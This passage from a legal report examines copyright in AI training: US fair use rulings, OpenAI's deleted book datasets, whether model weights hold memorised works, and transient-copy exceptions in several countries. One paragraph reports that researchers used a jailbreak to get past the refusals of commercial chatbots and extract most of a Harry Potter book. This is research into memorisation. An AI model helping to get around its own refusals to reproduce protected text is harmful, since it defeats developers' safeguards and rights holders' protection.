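Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's system created no new expression and only returned existing text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nevertheless expected parties in other AI cases to test her reasoning almost immediately. Madigan (2026) thinks the fair use analysis in the case should worry generative AI defendants, as he writes in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance.

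The purpose of a generative model is hard to describe. A chatbot can write poetry, fix software and summarise a contract, so it is hard to argue that it serves the same purpose as Bartz's thrillers. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* had already similarly distinguished the trial ruling in *Ross* because Ross's product didn't write anything. An image generator has a narrower range, and a court that focused on the product rather than the training, as the Third Circuit did, could find its purpose close to a stock photographer's.

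Developers could also have trouble showing that their copying was necessary. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, for instance by paying staff writers to produce examples of good prose. He still found the copying reasonably necessary, because a language model needs billions of words and any one book was about as reasonable a choice as another. The Third Circuit was less lenient with Ross, which had a free alternative.

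The two rulings may be compatible. Ross needed questions about the law and could have written them from public judgments, but nobody has shown that public-domain pictures alone would produce an equally good image generator. If a company did build one from public-domain and licensed pictures, copyright owners in other cases could cite it as proof that copying their work was easier but not necessary. That argument would be strongest in the Third Circuit, since judges in California and New York don't have to follow *Ross*.

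### The OpenAI cases in New York

Newspapers, authors and others have sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The defendants have asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They argue that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier cases, as quoted by the Copyright Alliance, which opposed them in October 2026.

Those earlier cases include Google Books, the image search engines and the software cases. The Alliance's basic reply is that fair use depends on the facts, so an earlier defendant's success doesn't give later ones a general right to make intermediate copies. It tries to distinguish each group, and cites *Ross* to argue that AI training isn't transformative. It also argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against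 fair use.

Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, which has been generous to searchable archives but ruled against Texaco's photocopying and TVEyes' video clips. The court allowed Google to keep millions of scanned books, so retention alone is unlikely to defeat OpenAI. But the court also focuses on what reaches the public, and OpenAI is in a weaker position there than Anthropic was. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* didn't allege that Claude gave users infringing text, whereas *The New York Times* filed examples of ChatGPT's models reproducing long passages from its articles.

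### The datasets that OpenAI deleted

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early language model, lists two collections called Books1 and Books2 among the training data. The writers suing OpenAI say the books came from LibGen. In correspondence that became public in May 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had stopped using both collections for training in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because of "non-use". The writers' lawyers estimated that the collections probably held more than 100,000 published books.

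The authors suing OpenAI used the deletion against it, although deletion should help OpenAI if deleted copies are harmless. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had deleted the books because it knew that copying them was illegal, which could support a finding of wilful infringement. For 100,000 eligible books, that finding would raise the maximum damages from $3 billion to $15 billion.

OpenAI later said that its reasons for the deletion were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She objected that OpenAI had first given non-use as the reason and then claimed that its reasons were privileged. She also thought that OpenAI had put its state of mind in issue by denying wilful infringement. OpenAI disputed the ruling.

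Wang ruled on what evidence the authors could see and did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Companies delete old data for ordinary reasons, and asking a lawyer before deleting something isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The deletion also came about a year before the first authors sued, so the authors would struggle to get OpenAI sanctioned for destroying evidence unless it already expected a lawsuit. But in the same correspondence that gave non-use as the reason for the deletion, OpenAI's lawyers said that it had deleted none of the other data used to train GPT-3. The authors can ask why, if non-use was the reason, OpenAI deleted only the books.

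There may be an innocent explanation, such as the company continuing to use the other data for newer models. But the episode shows that a judge may treat a deliberate deletion very differently from a GPU overwriting its last batch, because a deliberate deletion raises the question of motive.

### Whether developers delete their training data

The argument that training copies are temporary assumes that developers delete them. Batch copies disappear automatically in every training run, but stored datasets matter more legally, and the evidence mostly suggests that developers keep them.

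Anthropic kept its library even after the company became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, according to an internal document that Alsup quoted. OpenAI deleted two book collections but, according to its lawyers, still had the rest of GPT-3's data about four years after training the model. Of LAION and Stability, only LAION says it deleted its pictures, and it never trained a generator on them. No major developer in these cases has shown that it routinely deletes a whole training set when a training run ends. But these are only a few examples, and lawsuits tend to uncover the worst ones, so they don't establish what every company does.

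Storage is so cheap that developers have little financial reason to delete their copies. The pictures in the Getty case took up about 220 terabytes. At Amazon's standard list price of roughly 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost about $5,000 a month, a small sum for a company that used 150,000 GPU-hours on training.

Training data can also be reused. Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* describes Anthropic's engineers training models on more, fewer and different books, then comparing the results. They could do this only because Anthropic had kept the library. This reuse undermines the claim that the files existed only for one training run.

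Keeping data can also help copyright owners. A developer may need the originals to tell an owner whether it used her work. In 2024, OpenAI let *The New York Times*'s lawyers search its training data on computers it had set up for them. If OpenAI had deleted everything, the newspaper would have had much more trouble proving which articles OpenAI had copied.

Anthropic withdrew a spreadsheet listing what had gone into its training mixes and gave little account of how it had used its library. Judge Alsup held these gaps against Anthropic because it had the burden of proof. A developer that deletes both its books and its records could be in the same position. It might do better to delete the works but keep a list of what they were, where it got them and when it deleted them. The list would also support its claim that the copies were temporary, but it would help identify copyright owners who could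 sue.

A lawsuit can prevent a developer from deleting its copies. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September. The order covered chatbot output, not training data, but the duty to preserve evidence also applies to datasets. Once a copyright owner sues, a developer that planned to delete its training files at the end of a run may have to keep them for years. A fair judge wouldn't count that period against the developer, but the developer would have to show that it had planned the deletion before the lawsuit. That would be difficult if its engineers had written that they would store everything forever.

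## Whether the trained model keeps a copy

A developer that deleted all its training data after a training run would still have the weights. If those weights contain a copy of the lighthouse photograph, that copy is not transient, because the developer keeps it and earns money from it. The copy in the weights would also undermine the defence of the batch copies, because they would have helped to make it.

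In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out that if a model contains a copy of a work, everyone who downloads the model's weights makes another copy, even if nobody ever prompts it for that work. Lemley is a law professor who has represented AI developers, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases. Cooper is a computer scientist who studies memorisation, which occurs when a model retains all or part of a training work closely enough that someone can extract it.

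### What the size of the file can prove

Defenders of training usually start with the size of the model. Stable Diffusion's file is 3.44 gigabytes, or about one and a half bytes for each of its 2.3 billion training pictures. That is too little to hold a photograph, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation is right that the model can't be storing copies of all the pictures.

But the model file is large enough to hold many individual pictures. A latent, from which a decoder can rebuild a recognisable picture, takes up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the file held nothing but latents, it would have room for about 105,000, so at that quality it could hold at most one training picture in 22,000. A hundred pictures would take up only 0.1% of the file.

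The average is an even worse guide for language models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The average share of the weights for a novel of 100,000 tokens is about 930 bytes, enough for one paragraph, yet the model can produce at least one novel almost in full.

In 2022, Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, said that the company had taken 100 terabytes of images and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file". The artists suing Stability quote him in their amended complaint. Lemley and Cooper think that calling training "compression" is technically accurate, because a model that predicts its training data well is a compact description of that data. But this doesn't mean that every image can be recovered. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and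 the law professor James Grimmelmann have refined his comparison by adding that some parts of the JPEG are perfectly sharp.

### Getting works back out of a model

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each time a passage appears in a batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make each token in the passage slightly more likely to follow the tokens before it. Training on other texts mostly outweighs the effect of a single appearance, but if the passage appears hundreds of times, the correct token can become overwhelmingly likely at every step, and the model will then continue the passage word for word.

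Nobody can identify the weights that hold a particular passage, so researchers test for memorisation by trying to make the model reproduce its training data, a method called extraction.

The best-known study of images, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), is now out of date because it tested an early version of Stable Diffusion. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data and gave the model each picture's caption 500 times. They looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same output, then compared those outputs with the originals. From 175 million generated pictures, they recovered near-copies of 109 training pictures.

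The EFF described the odds in this research as less than one in a million, even with a prompt designed to reproduce a particular picture. That is the rate per generated picture. The rate per targeted picture was about one in 3,200, which is more useful to a photographer who wants to know whether the model kept a copy of hers. The researchers targeted the pictures most likely to be memorised, so both rates are presumably much higher than they would be for ordinary pictures.

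Later work on books extracted far more text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match to the reference text. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American usage. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the model produced hundreds of pages of it almost verbatim.

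The researchers then tried *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta. Meta had trained on this book too. Given prompts of various lengths from the novel's opening, the model wrote plausible prose that named some of Kadrey's characters but didn't reproduce his text.

Companies that offer chatbots usually add filters to block such output. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1, all commercial models that their developers have since replaced. With Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. A filter can therefore hide a memorised book from ordinary users without removing it from the weights.

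### How much a model memorises

Published estimates of the share of training text that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating these figures as general facts, because each is an average for particular models, data and extraction methods. The estimates also measure memorised sequences of text rather than works. A model that had memorised one famous paragraph from every novel would have a very low memorisation rate, though a judge might find that it contained part of every novel.

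Estimates of how much training text a model can reproduce depend heavily on the method. Early studies mostly took the model's most likely token at each step and counted only exact matches. Newer studies run the same prompt hundreds or thousands of times and find passages that the older method missed. Some also count near-copies and find even more. Older figures are therefore probably too low for the models they describe.

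Duplication in the training data is the best-established risk factor. The contrast between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* is consistent with this, since fans and critics have quoted Rowling's book widely online. Results also vary with the model's size, its version and the work tested, so a test of one model is weak evidence about another.

If a photographer posts the lighthouse picture once, on her own site, the risk that the model keeps a copy is probably low. The risk rises if a thousand wallpaper sites repost it, because the list of links may then include the picture many times. A model may therefore be most likely to keep the works that other people have copied most, with or without permission.

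Researchers have also extracted material that copyright hardly protects, so the number of items a model has memorised doesn't show how many infringements there are. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, cite phone numbers and a generic mannequin that shops use to display T-shirts.

### Whether a memorised work is a copy in law

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model is a copy, in the copyright sense, of whatever it has memorised. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This fits the American definition of a copy quite well. The definition covers works that only a machine can read, so it doesn't matter that people can't read the weights directly. Duration isn't a problem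 either, because the weights persist.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, which makes it difficult to decide whether it contains a copy of a work. Cooper and Grimmelmann require the probability of reproducing the work to be high enough to rule out coincidence. They compare the model to a probabilistic jukebox, which still contains a record even if it plays that song only occasionally. If any chance of reproducing a work were enough, every language model would be a copy of every book, because it gives at least a tiny probability to any sequence of words.

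Coincidence is fairly easy to rule out for long passages. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get fifty in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts. If it reproduces a passage of fifty tokens once in a thousand attempts, it must have learned that passage. Stock phrases and legal boilerplate are exceptions, because a model could predict them without having kept any particular source.

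Haviv and colleagues reply that extraction shows only that a model contains information from which a determined user can produce a copy. An MP3 file counts as a copy because ordinary software reliably plays it. An encrypted PDF arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key, though it contains just as much information as the unencrypted file. They argue that extraction is unreliable and depends on what the user already knows. For instance, Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by using text from the book as prompts. On this view, the user makes the copy by prompting, much as Cablevision's customers made recordings by ordering them.

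The objection about prior knowledge is reasonable when the prompt is long and the output is short, but it is weak for the Harry Potter test, in which a snippet produced 304 pages that it couldn't have contained. *Sandman Slim* is also a rough control. The researchers supplied the same kind of prompt and got no book back, so the prompt alone can't explain the Harry Potter result.

The comparison with Cablevision may settle who is responsible for an output, but not whether the model contains a copy. The recordings were on Cablevision's hard disks no matter who had ordered them.

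Haviv and colleagues are more persuasive about retrieval, since it would be odd to call something a copy if nobody could ever recover the work from it. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a similar view and find a copy only where the work is "straightforward to extract". Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but, on current evidence, not of *Sandman Slim*. A work that takes thousands of attempts to extract would be a hard case. Lemley and Cooper find this extraction test unsatisfying as policy, but they think it is the most likely outcome under current law.

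American judges have not ruled on whether a trained model keeps a copy of works in its training data, though they have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing derivative of all of them. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report treats anything contained in the weights as a fixed copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case for this view. A copy in the weights could still be fair use, as Judge Alsup's ruling for Anthropic suggests. But he relied on the filters that kept memorised text from users, and anyone can download the weights of a model like Llama and run them without a filter.

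### Getty Images and the memory chip

Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself, so it needed to show that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". English law forbids importing or distributing an article that is an infringing copy, which can include one made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, such as a file in the cloud. That helped Getty, because Stability distributed software rather than discs.

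Getty's central argument was that "as soon as it is made, the AI model is an infringing copy". So Getty relied mainly on how Stability had made the model, not on proof that anyone could extract particular photographs from it.

*Sony v Ball*, an English case from 2004, concerned chips that let PlayStation 2 consoles run unauthorised games. The judge ruled that a console's memory chip became an infringing copy while it contained data from such a game, however briefly. The decision is unhelpful to AI developers in one respect, because a copy in memory can infringe under English law even if it soon disappears.

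But Smith used the case against Getty. In a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, she contrasted the weights with the chip, which "became an infringing copy for a short time". She found that Stable Diffusion does not store any of the works and never has. She thought the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, and called Getty's submission "entirely misconceived". Copying works to make an article therefore doesn't make the article an infringing copy unless it contains a copy at some point.

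The Getty ruling is the most favourable one for the claim that the model keeps nothing. It covers only the works Getty sued over and rests on the evidence in that trial, so it doesn't contradict the 109 pictures Carlini extracted. An expert had testified that a single training image has only a limited effect on the weights, which is true of most images but not of heavily duplicated ones. A photographer who could show an English court that the model reproduces her own picture would have a different case from Getty's.

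Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026) reports that Getty received permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) is about the hearing before the Court of Appeal.

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result about a different model. GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its system generates text by probability and doesn't store works. The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under EU law. OpenAI has appealed.

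The two rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. GEMA could compare its members' lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and argue that the words could not have come from anywhere else. Lyrics are also short and repeated on many websites, so they are among the kinds of work most likely to be memorised.

On 31 July 2026, the same chamber decided GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software turns short text prompts into songs. A commentary in Conventus Law describes the evidence. Suno had trained on millions of recordings taken from YouTube, including six compositions at issue, such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". When GEMA gave the software only the lyrics, a style and the title, the software produced songs with recognisably the same melodies.

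Prompting a model with lyrics to see what melody it produces is a cleverer test than asking it to continue a novel, because the prompt is words and the result is music. Lyrics limit where the stresses fall, but a composer could set the same words to quite different music. GEMA had put no melody into the prompt, and the judges concluded that the melodies could only have come from the model. This largely answers the objection that the output depends on what the user already knew.

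Suno argued that its parameters couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. But 1% of two million recordings would be 20,000 songs, and GEMA was suing over six. The judges rejected the argument for essentially that reason, and added that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set.

GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno's better argument was that this repetition had provoked the results. The judges replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the weights and probabilities stay the same. They accepted one matching output per work as proof. They were right about steering, but someone who keeps the closest match from 176 attempts is more likely to find an accidental resemblance than someone who makes four. The judges also refused Suno's request for an expert opinion. Conventus Law expects the 176 prompts to feature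 in an appeal.

In the OpenAI case, the chamber had described the model as taking over the lyrics completely. In the Suno case it required less, because audio models discard fine detail by design. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which drops sounds that people can't hear but is still a copy of the song. It also held that the reproduction right doesn't require a model to produce the work reliably. American courts might well disagree if Lemley and Cooper are right that ease of extraction will be decisive for them.

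Suno couldn't rely on the German version of the general mining exception. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble a training dataset, but held that keeping a work in the weights goes beyond analysis. Suno had also obtained the recordings unlawfully, by getting around YouTube's protection against downloading. The judges added that if developers can't prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

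That last remark would make the memorisation of six songs a reason to forbid copying millions of others. It seems too broad, since most works probably leave nothing recoverable in a model, and the judges could protect the six songs without going that far. It also fits poorly with Szpunar's later opinion that the mining exception generally permits training.

Suno also invoked the temporary-copies exception for the copies of generated songs that it held briefly in working memory and on servers near its users. The judges rejected this argument for two reasons. The copies had independent economic significance, because they let users play songs instantly and so raised Suno's profits. They also served no lawful use, because the songs were infringing. The second reason is stronger, because faster playback looks like the kind of efficiency gain that the 2012 *Infopaq* order excused. The ruling concerned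 copies of outputs, but the second reason would also apply to a developer's batch copies if they helped to put an infringing copy into the weights.

### A German ruling on American fair use

GEMA also persuaded the court to rule on Suno's training, which had taken place in the United States. A German procedural rule for collecting societies let the judges hear the whole dispute, and they applied American law to the training. They treated Suno's downloads, format conversions and back-ups as reproductions, citing *Sega* to show that intermediate copies count. They did not decide whether the weights were also a copy under American law.

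They then rejected fair use on all four factors:

- **Purpose.** A model that memorises a song and regenerates it hasn't transformed it. The use was also commercial, and getting around YouTube's protection showed bad faith.
- **Nature of the work.** The songs were highly creative, and Suno took their expression, not facts or functional elements.
- **Amount.** Suno copied the songs in full, and the results reached the public.
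- **Market.** Suno had to disprove harm and hadn't done so. Its free tier offered substitutes for the originals.

The judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the training material in those cases hadn't reappeared in what users saw. Alsup himself had written that if the outputs infringed, "Authors would have a different case". The judges didn't decide whether the weights were a copy under American law, but Suno still lost its defence for the downloads because of memorisation. A developer can't rely on the claim that it made its early copies only for analysis if the finished product reproduces the analysed songs for the public.

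American judges don't have to follow this ruling. It isn't final, only collecting societies can use the jurisdictional rule, and it is unclear whether an American court would enforce the judgment. American copyright owners will probably find it most useful as an example of how to argue from outputs back to training copies.

### The Advocate General on the model itself

In his opinion in *Like Company*, Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copies made before and during training. This division is sensible because a developer could need permission for the dataset and still have a model that contains no copies. But he considers this part of the case hypothetical. Without evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, nobody can say whether Gemini memorised them, so the case is poorly suited to deciding what memorisation means in EU law.

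### Works that the model doesn't memorise

If the lighthouse photograph leaves only a slight statistical trace, the model keeps no copy of it. Smith would agree, and the Munich judges' reasoning supports the same conclusion, since they treated learned patterns as the result of lawful analysis. Conventus Law observes that the reasoning that made Suno directly liable for offering its model would not apply to a developer whose model doesn't memorise.

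The photographer could still sue over the stored dataset, which was a copy regardless of what happened later. But she would find it harder to argue that the European exception doesn't cover the batch copies, because she could no longer point to a lasting copy at the end of the process.

A developer can't know in advance which works a model will memorise. Whether it memorises a picture depends partly on how often the picture or its duplicates reappear later in training. If the lawfulness of a batch copy depends on the finished weights, a copy that lasted one second could turn out to be unlawful weeks after the GPU erased it. A court could avoid this by looking at the developer's purpose in making the copy, since developers generally don't want their models to memorise. The Munich judges instead placed the risk of memorisation on the developer.

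A developer cannot easily prove that its model has memorised nothing. A failed extraction may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompts, and newer methods keep finding passages that older ones missed. But a developer can remove duplicates before training, test the model on the works that appear most often, and keep the results. This would make it believable that a particular photograph isn't in the weights, especially one that appeared once among 2.3 billion.

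A model could produce infringing pictures even if it memorised no single picture. Haviv and colleagues show generated images of Super Mario in new poses and styles that, as far as they know, are not in the training data. The model learned the character from many pictures without keeping a close copy of any of them. Nintendo could still object to the output, because copyright protects a distinctive character as well as each drawing of him.

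## Transient copies in other countries' laws

A developer in Japan can store the lighthouse photograph for analysis without arguing that the copy is brief, but in Australia could need a licence even for a copy held in a GPU for a second. Both countries belong to the same copyright treaties, which give them wide discretion over how to treat temporary copies.

### What the treaties left open

Article 9 of the Berne Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction "in any manner or form", as quoted in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026). The article doesn't mention how long a reproduction has to last, and it lets each country create exceptions within the limits of the three-step test.

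In December 1996, delegates met in Geneva to negotiate the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which updated the Berne rules for digital media. Draft Article 7 would have extended the reproduction right to temporary copies in every member country, but let each country choose whether to exempt transient or incidental copies made during an authorised or lawful use. Telecommunications companies and some delegations feared that browsing would infringe copyright in countries without the exemption, and the delegates dropped the article.

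The delegates instead adopted an agreed statement, a note on how to interpret the treaty. It confirms that the reproduction right applies in full to digital uses, and that storing a work digitally in an electronic medium is a reproduction. The delegates passed the sentence on storage by majority vote rather than by consensus, and they didn't define "storage". A picture on a cloud disk is clearly stored, but it is debatable whether a GPU that holds one for 0.9 seconds stores it. American law can therefore exclude transitory copies from the reproduction right, and EU law can include them but exempt some, without either clearly breaching the treaty.

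The phrase "transient or incidental" outlived the draft article. It reappeared in the EU's temporary-copies exception and in the British, Swiss and Indian statutes.

### Exemptions for brief or incidental copies

**United Kingdom.** Section 28A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 repeats the five conditions of the EU's Article 5(1) almost word for word. The British *Meltwater* judgment on browsing concerned this exemption, which survived Brexit. A stored dataset should therefore fall outside the exemption, as it does under EU law, and a batch copy has a reasonable chance of qualifying.

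Section 28A doesn't cover computer programs or databases, so a developer that trains a model on source code can't rely on it even for a batch copy of the code. In the EU, a developer that can't use the temporary copying exception can usually rely on the general text and data mining exception instead. The nearest British equivalent, section 29A, covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that can't satisfy section 28A will usually need a licence. Getty dropped its claim about training, so the English court never decided whether section 28A applies to a training run.

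In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the UK government asked whether it should clarify how section 28A applies to AI training, and how it could do so without undermining the exemption's original purpose. At the time it preferred a new exception for commercial data mining, with an opt-out for copyright owners, so it probably did not think that section 28A already covered ordinary training. By March 2026 it had abandoned that preference after strong opposition from the creative industries and had not settled on a replacement.

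**Switzerland.** Article 24a of the Swiss Copyright Act sets much the same conditions as section 28A. Swiss judges don't have to follow the EU court's rulings on those conditions, but may find them persuasive. Article 24d lets people copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and keep the copies afterwards as an archive or backup.

*Training von KI-Modellen und Urheberrecht* (Thouvenin, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) describes an intense debate in Switzerland over whether training is lawful. Its possible solutions include an exemption with an opt-out and a statutory licence, which would let developers use the works if they paid.

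**Canada.** Section 30.71 of the Canadian Copyright Act has three conditions:

1. The copy is an essential part of a technological process.
2. Its only purpose is to facilitate a use that doesn't infringe copyright.
3. It exists only for the duration of the process.

The section has no separate test of economic significance, so a Canadian court would have less reason to ask whether the developer profits from the copy. It also doesn't require deletion to be automatic. The argument that a whole training run is one process therefore has a better chance in Canada than in Europe, at least if the developer deletes the dataset when the run ends. Copyright owners would answer that the developer built the dataset before the process began. A developer that kept the files for its next model would clearly fail the third condition.

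**Australia.** Section 43A of the Australian Copyright Act permits temporary reproductions made as part of the technical process of making or receiving a communication. This covers ordinary browsing and may cover the original lighthouse file that a download tool holds for a few seconds, since the tool is receiving a communication from the photographer's website. It wouldn't cover the resized version that the tool then saves.

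Section 43B of Australia's Copyright Act exempts temporary reproductions made incidentally as a necessary part of a technical process of using a copy of the work. A batch copy fits that description well, but the exemption doesn't cover reproductions made from an infringing copy. If the developer stored the lighthouse picture without a licence or a defence, no batch copy loaded from that file is exempt. Building the dataset in another country doesn't avoid this, because section 43B also excludes reproductions made from a foreign copy that would have infringed if it had been made in Australia.

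This prevents a developer from treating the brief copy separately from the lasting one behind it, though it seems harsh when the brief copy lasts only a second. The European exception reaches a similar result less directly, through its lawful-use condition.

In October 2025, Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text and data mining exception for AI training, and the government turned to licensing options. Developers who train in Australia therefore have no broader mining exception to rely on when sections 43A and 43B don't cover their copies.

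Section 52(1) of the Indian Copyright Act has two exceptions for "transient or incidental storage". Clause (b) covers storage purely in the technical process of electronic transmission or communication to the public. Clause (c) covers storage to provide "electronic links, access or integration", as long as the owner hasn't expressly prohibited them. The person responsible loses the protection of clause (c) if they know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that the stored copy is infringing. An owner who complains in writing can make them stop facilitating access for 21 days, or until a court orders them to stop.

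These clauses suit internet providers and search engines. A GPU training a model isn't transmitting the lighthouse to anyone or giving anyone access to it, so a batch copy probably falls outside both clauses even though it is transient. The word "integration" appears beside links and access, and the 21-day procedure is designed for services that help other people reach the work, which weakens any argument that training is a form of integration.

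### Exemptions for analysis

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act permits people to use a work, to the extent necessary, when their purpose isn't to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or to let others enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, including statistical analysis of language, sounds or images from a large number of works. The exemption doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

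Article 30-4 doesn't require copies to be brief, so a developer can store the lighthouse picture for months if the training needs it. The article also doesn't contain an opt-out. Its limits depend on the developer's purpose. In a 2024 paper, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took the view that the exemption doesn't cover training meant partly to reproduce the creative expression in the training works. A company that fine-tuned a model on one photographer's pictures so that customers could generate close copies would fall outside the exemption, even if it deleted her files the same day.

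The agency also gave the example of a database that its owner sells for data analysis. Copying that database without paying would unreasonably prejudice the owner by taking away the customers it was made for. Brauneis made a similar distinction in American law between holiday photographs of stop signs and pictures taken specifically to train self-driving cars.

**Singapore.** Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". The Act defines this to include using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of data, and gives training a program to recognise images as an illustration. The definition is probably broad enough to cover training an image generator too, although generating images is a different task.

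A developer must meet several conditions:

- It makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
- It doesn't use the copy for any other purpose.
- It doesn't supply the copy to anyone else, except to verify its results or for collaborative research.
- It has lawful access to the material it copies, so it can't get around a paywall.
- The source isn't an infringing copy, or the developer doesn't know that it is. A stricter test applies to flagrantly infringing websites, where the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing what kind of site it was using.

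Owners can't remove this permission by contract, but the condition on supplying copies still gives them some protection. A developer could keep the lighthouse picture in its own dataset but couldn't sell the dataset to another company. If the finished weights held a memorised copy of the picture, publishing the model might also count as supplying that copy. LAION's list of links would cause less difficulty, since it doesn't contain the pictures.

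### One dataset and one batch under each law

Suppose a commercial developer without a licence downloads the picture of the lighthouse and millions of others from websites that lawfully display them. It stores the pictures for several weeks, then loads them into GPU memory in batches. The model memorises none of them. Suppose also that all of this happens in the country concerned. The table covers only the provisions named.

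| Provision | Stored dataset | Batch copy |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 28A | Almost certainly not exempt | Possibly exempt, if training is a lawful use |
| Switzerland, Article 24a | Almost certainly not exempt | Possibly exempt, for the same reason |
| Canada, section 30.71 | Probably not exempt, with a better argument if it exists for one run only | Probably exempt, if training is a non-infringing use |
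| Australia, sections 43A and 43B | Not exempt | Not exempt if loaded from an infringing dataset |
| India, section 52(1)(b) and (c) | Not exempt | Probably not exempt, because of its purpose |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
| Singapore, section 244 | Exempt if the developer meets the conditions | Exempt on the same conditions |

Most laws that exempt only short-lived copies also require the copy to serve a lawful use, but a copy kept too long isn't exempt, whatever its purpose. In Japan and Singapore, by contrast, how long a developer keeps the copies matters mainly as evidence of why it wants them.

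The analysis rules seem better suited to AI training. The harm a photographer fears comes from what the model produces or from lost licence fees, and neither depends much on whether the developer kept her picture for a second or a month. A brevity rule also favours developers who stream pictures instead of storing them, even if the finished model is identical. But an analysis rule takes more control away from photographers. Most photographers in Japan can't refuse or charge for training that falls within Article 30-4, so their remaining protection depends heavily on how courts interpret "unreasonably prejudice".

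### ANI v. OpenAI

The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 over the use of its articles to train and operate ChatGPT. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its work before trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused the injunction on 24 July 2026.

OpenAI argued that copying during training is an intermediate step and that the model has no access to the data once training ends. The Broadband India Forum, an industry group on OpenAI's side, called the storage incidental. According to Bansal, neither relied on the clauses about transient or incidental storage.

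Their opponents argued that clause (b) didn't apply. The Indian Music Industry, which represents record companies, said OpenAI's use wasn't transient or incidental storage. Adarsh Ramanujan, one of two advisers the court had appointed, took the same view of the temporary copies made in training. He added that storing a work even once infringes copyright, whether or not the copy is later deleted. Mahajan (2025), in *ANI v. Open AI*, had already argued that the defence would be weak because of how generative models process and store data.

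The other adviser, Arul George Scaria, thought OpenAI's use was non-expressive and didn't infringe. He argued that Indian law mentions storage only as a form of reproduction, so owners have no separate right to control storage.

Bansal agreed with Ramanujan that deleting ANI's articles after training would make no difference. Since 1994, the Indian reproduction right has expressly included storing a literary work "in any medium by electronic means", and Bansal saw no distinction in those words between temporary and permanent storage. OpenAI had admitted storing the articles at least temporarily. Bansal didn't decide whether clause (b) could excuse the copies, and mentioned clause (c) only to compare its wording with that of another provision.

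OpenAI succeeded, provisionally, under section 52(1)(a), which permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Bansal reasoned as follows:

1. Parliament expressly limited some other exceptions to non-commercial uses but not this one, so a commercial developer can rely on it.
2. A company's use can be private, and only OpenAI's models have access to the stored articles.
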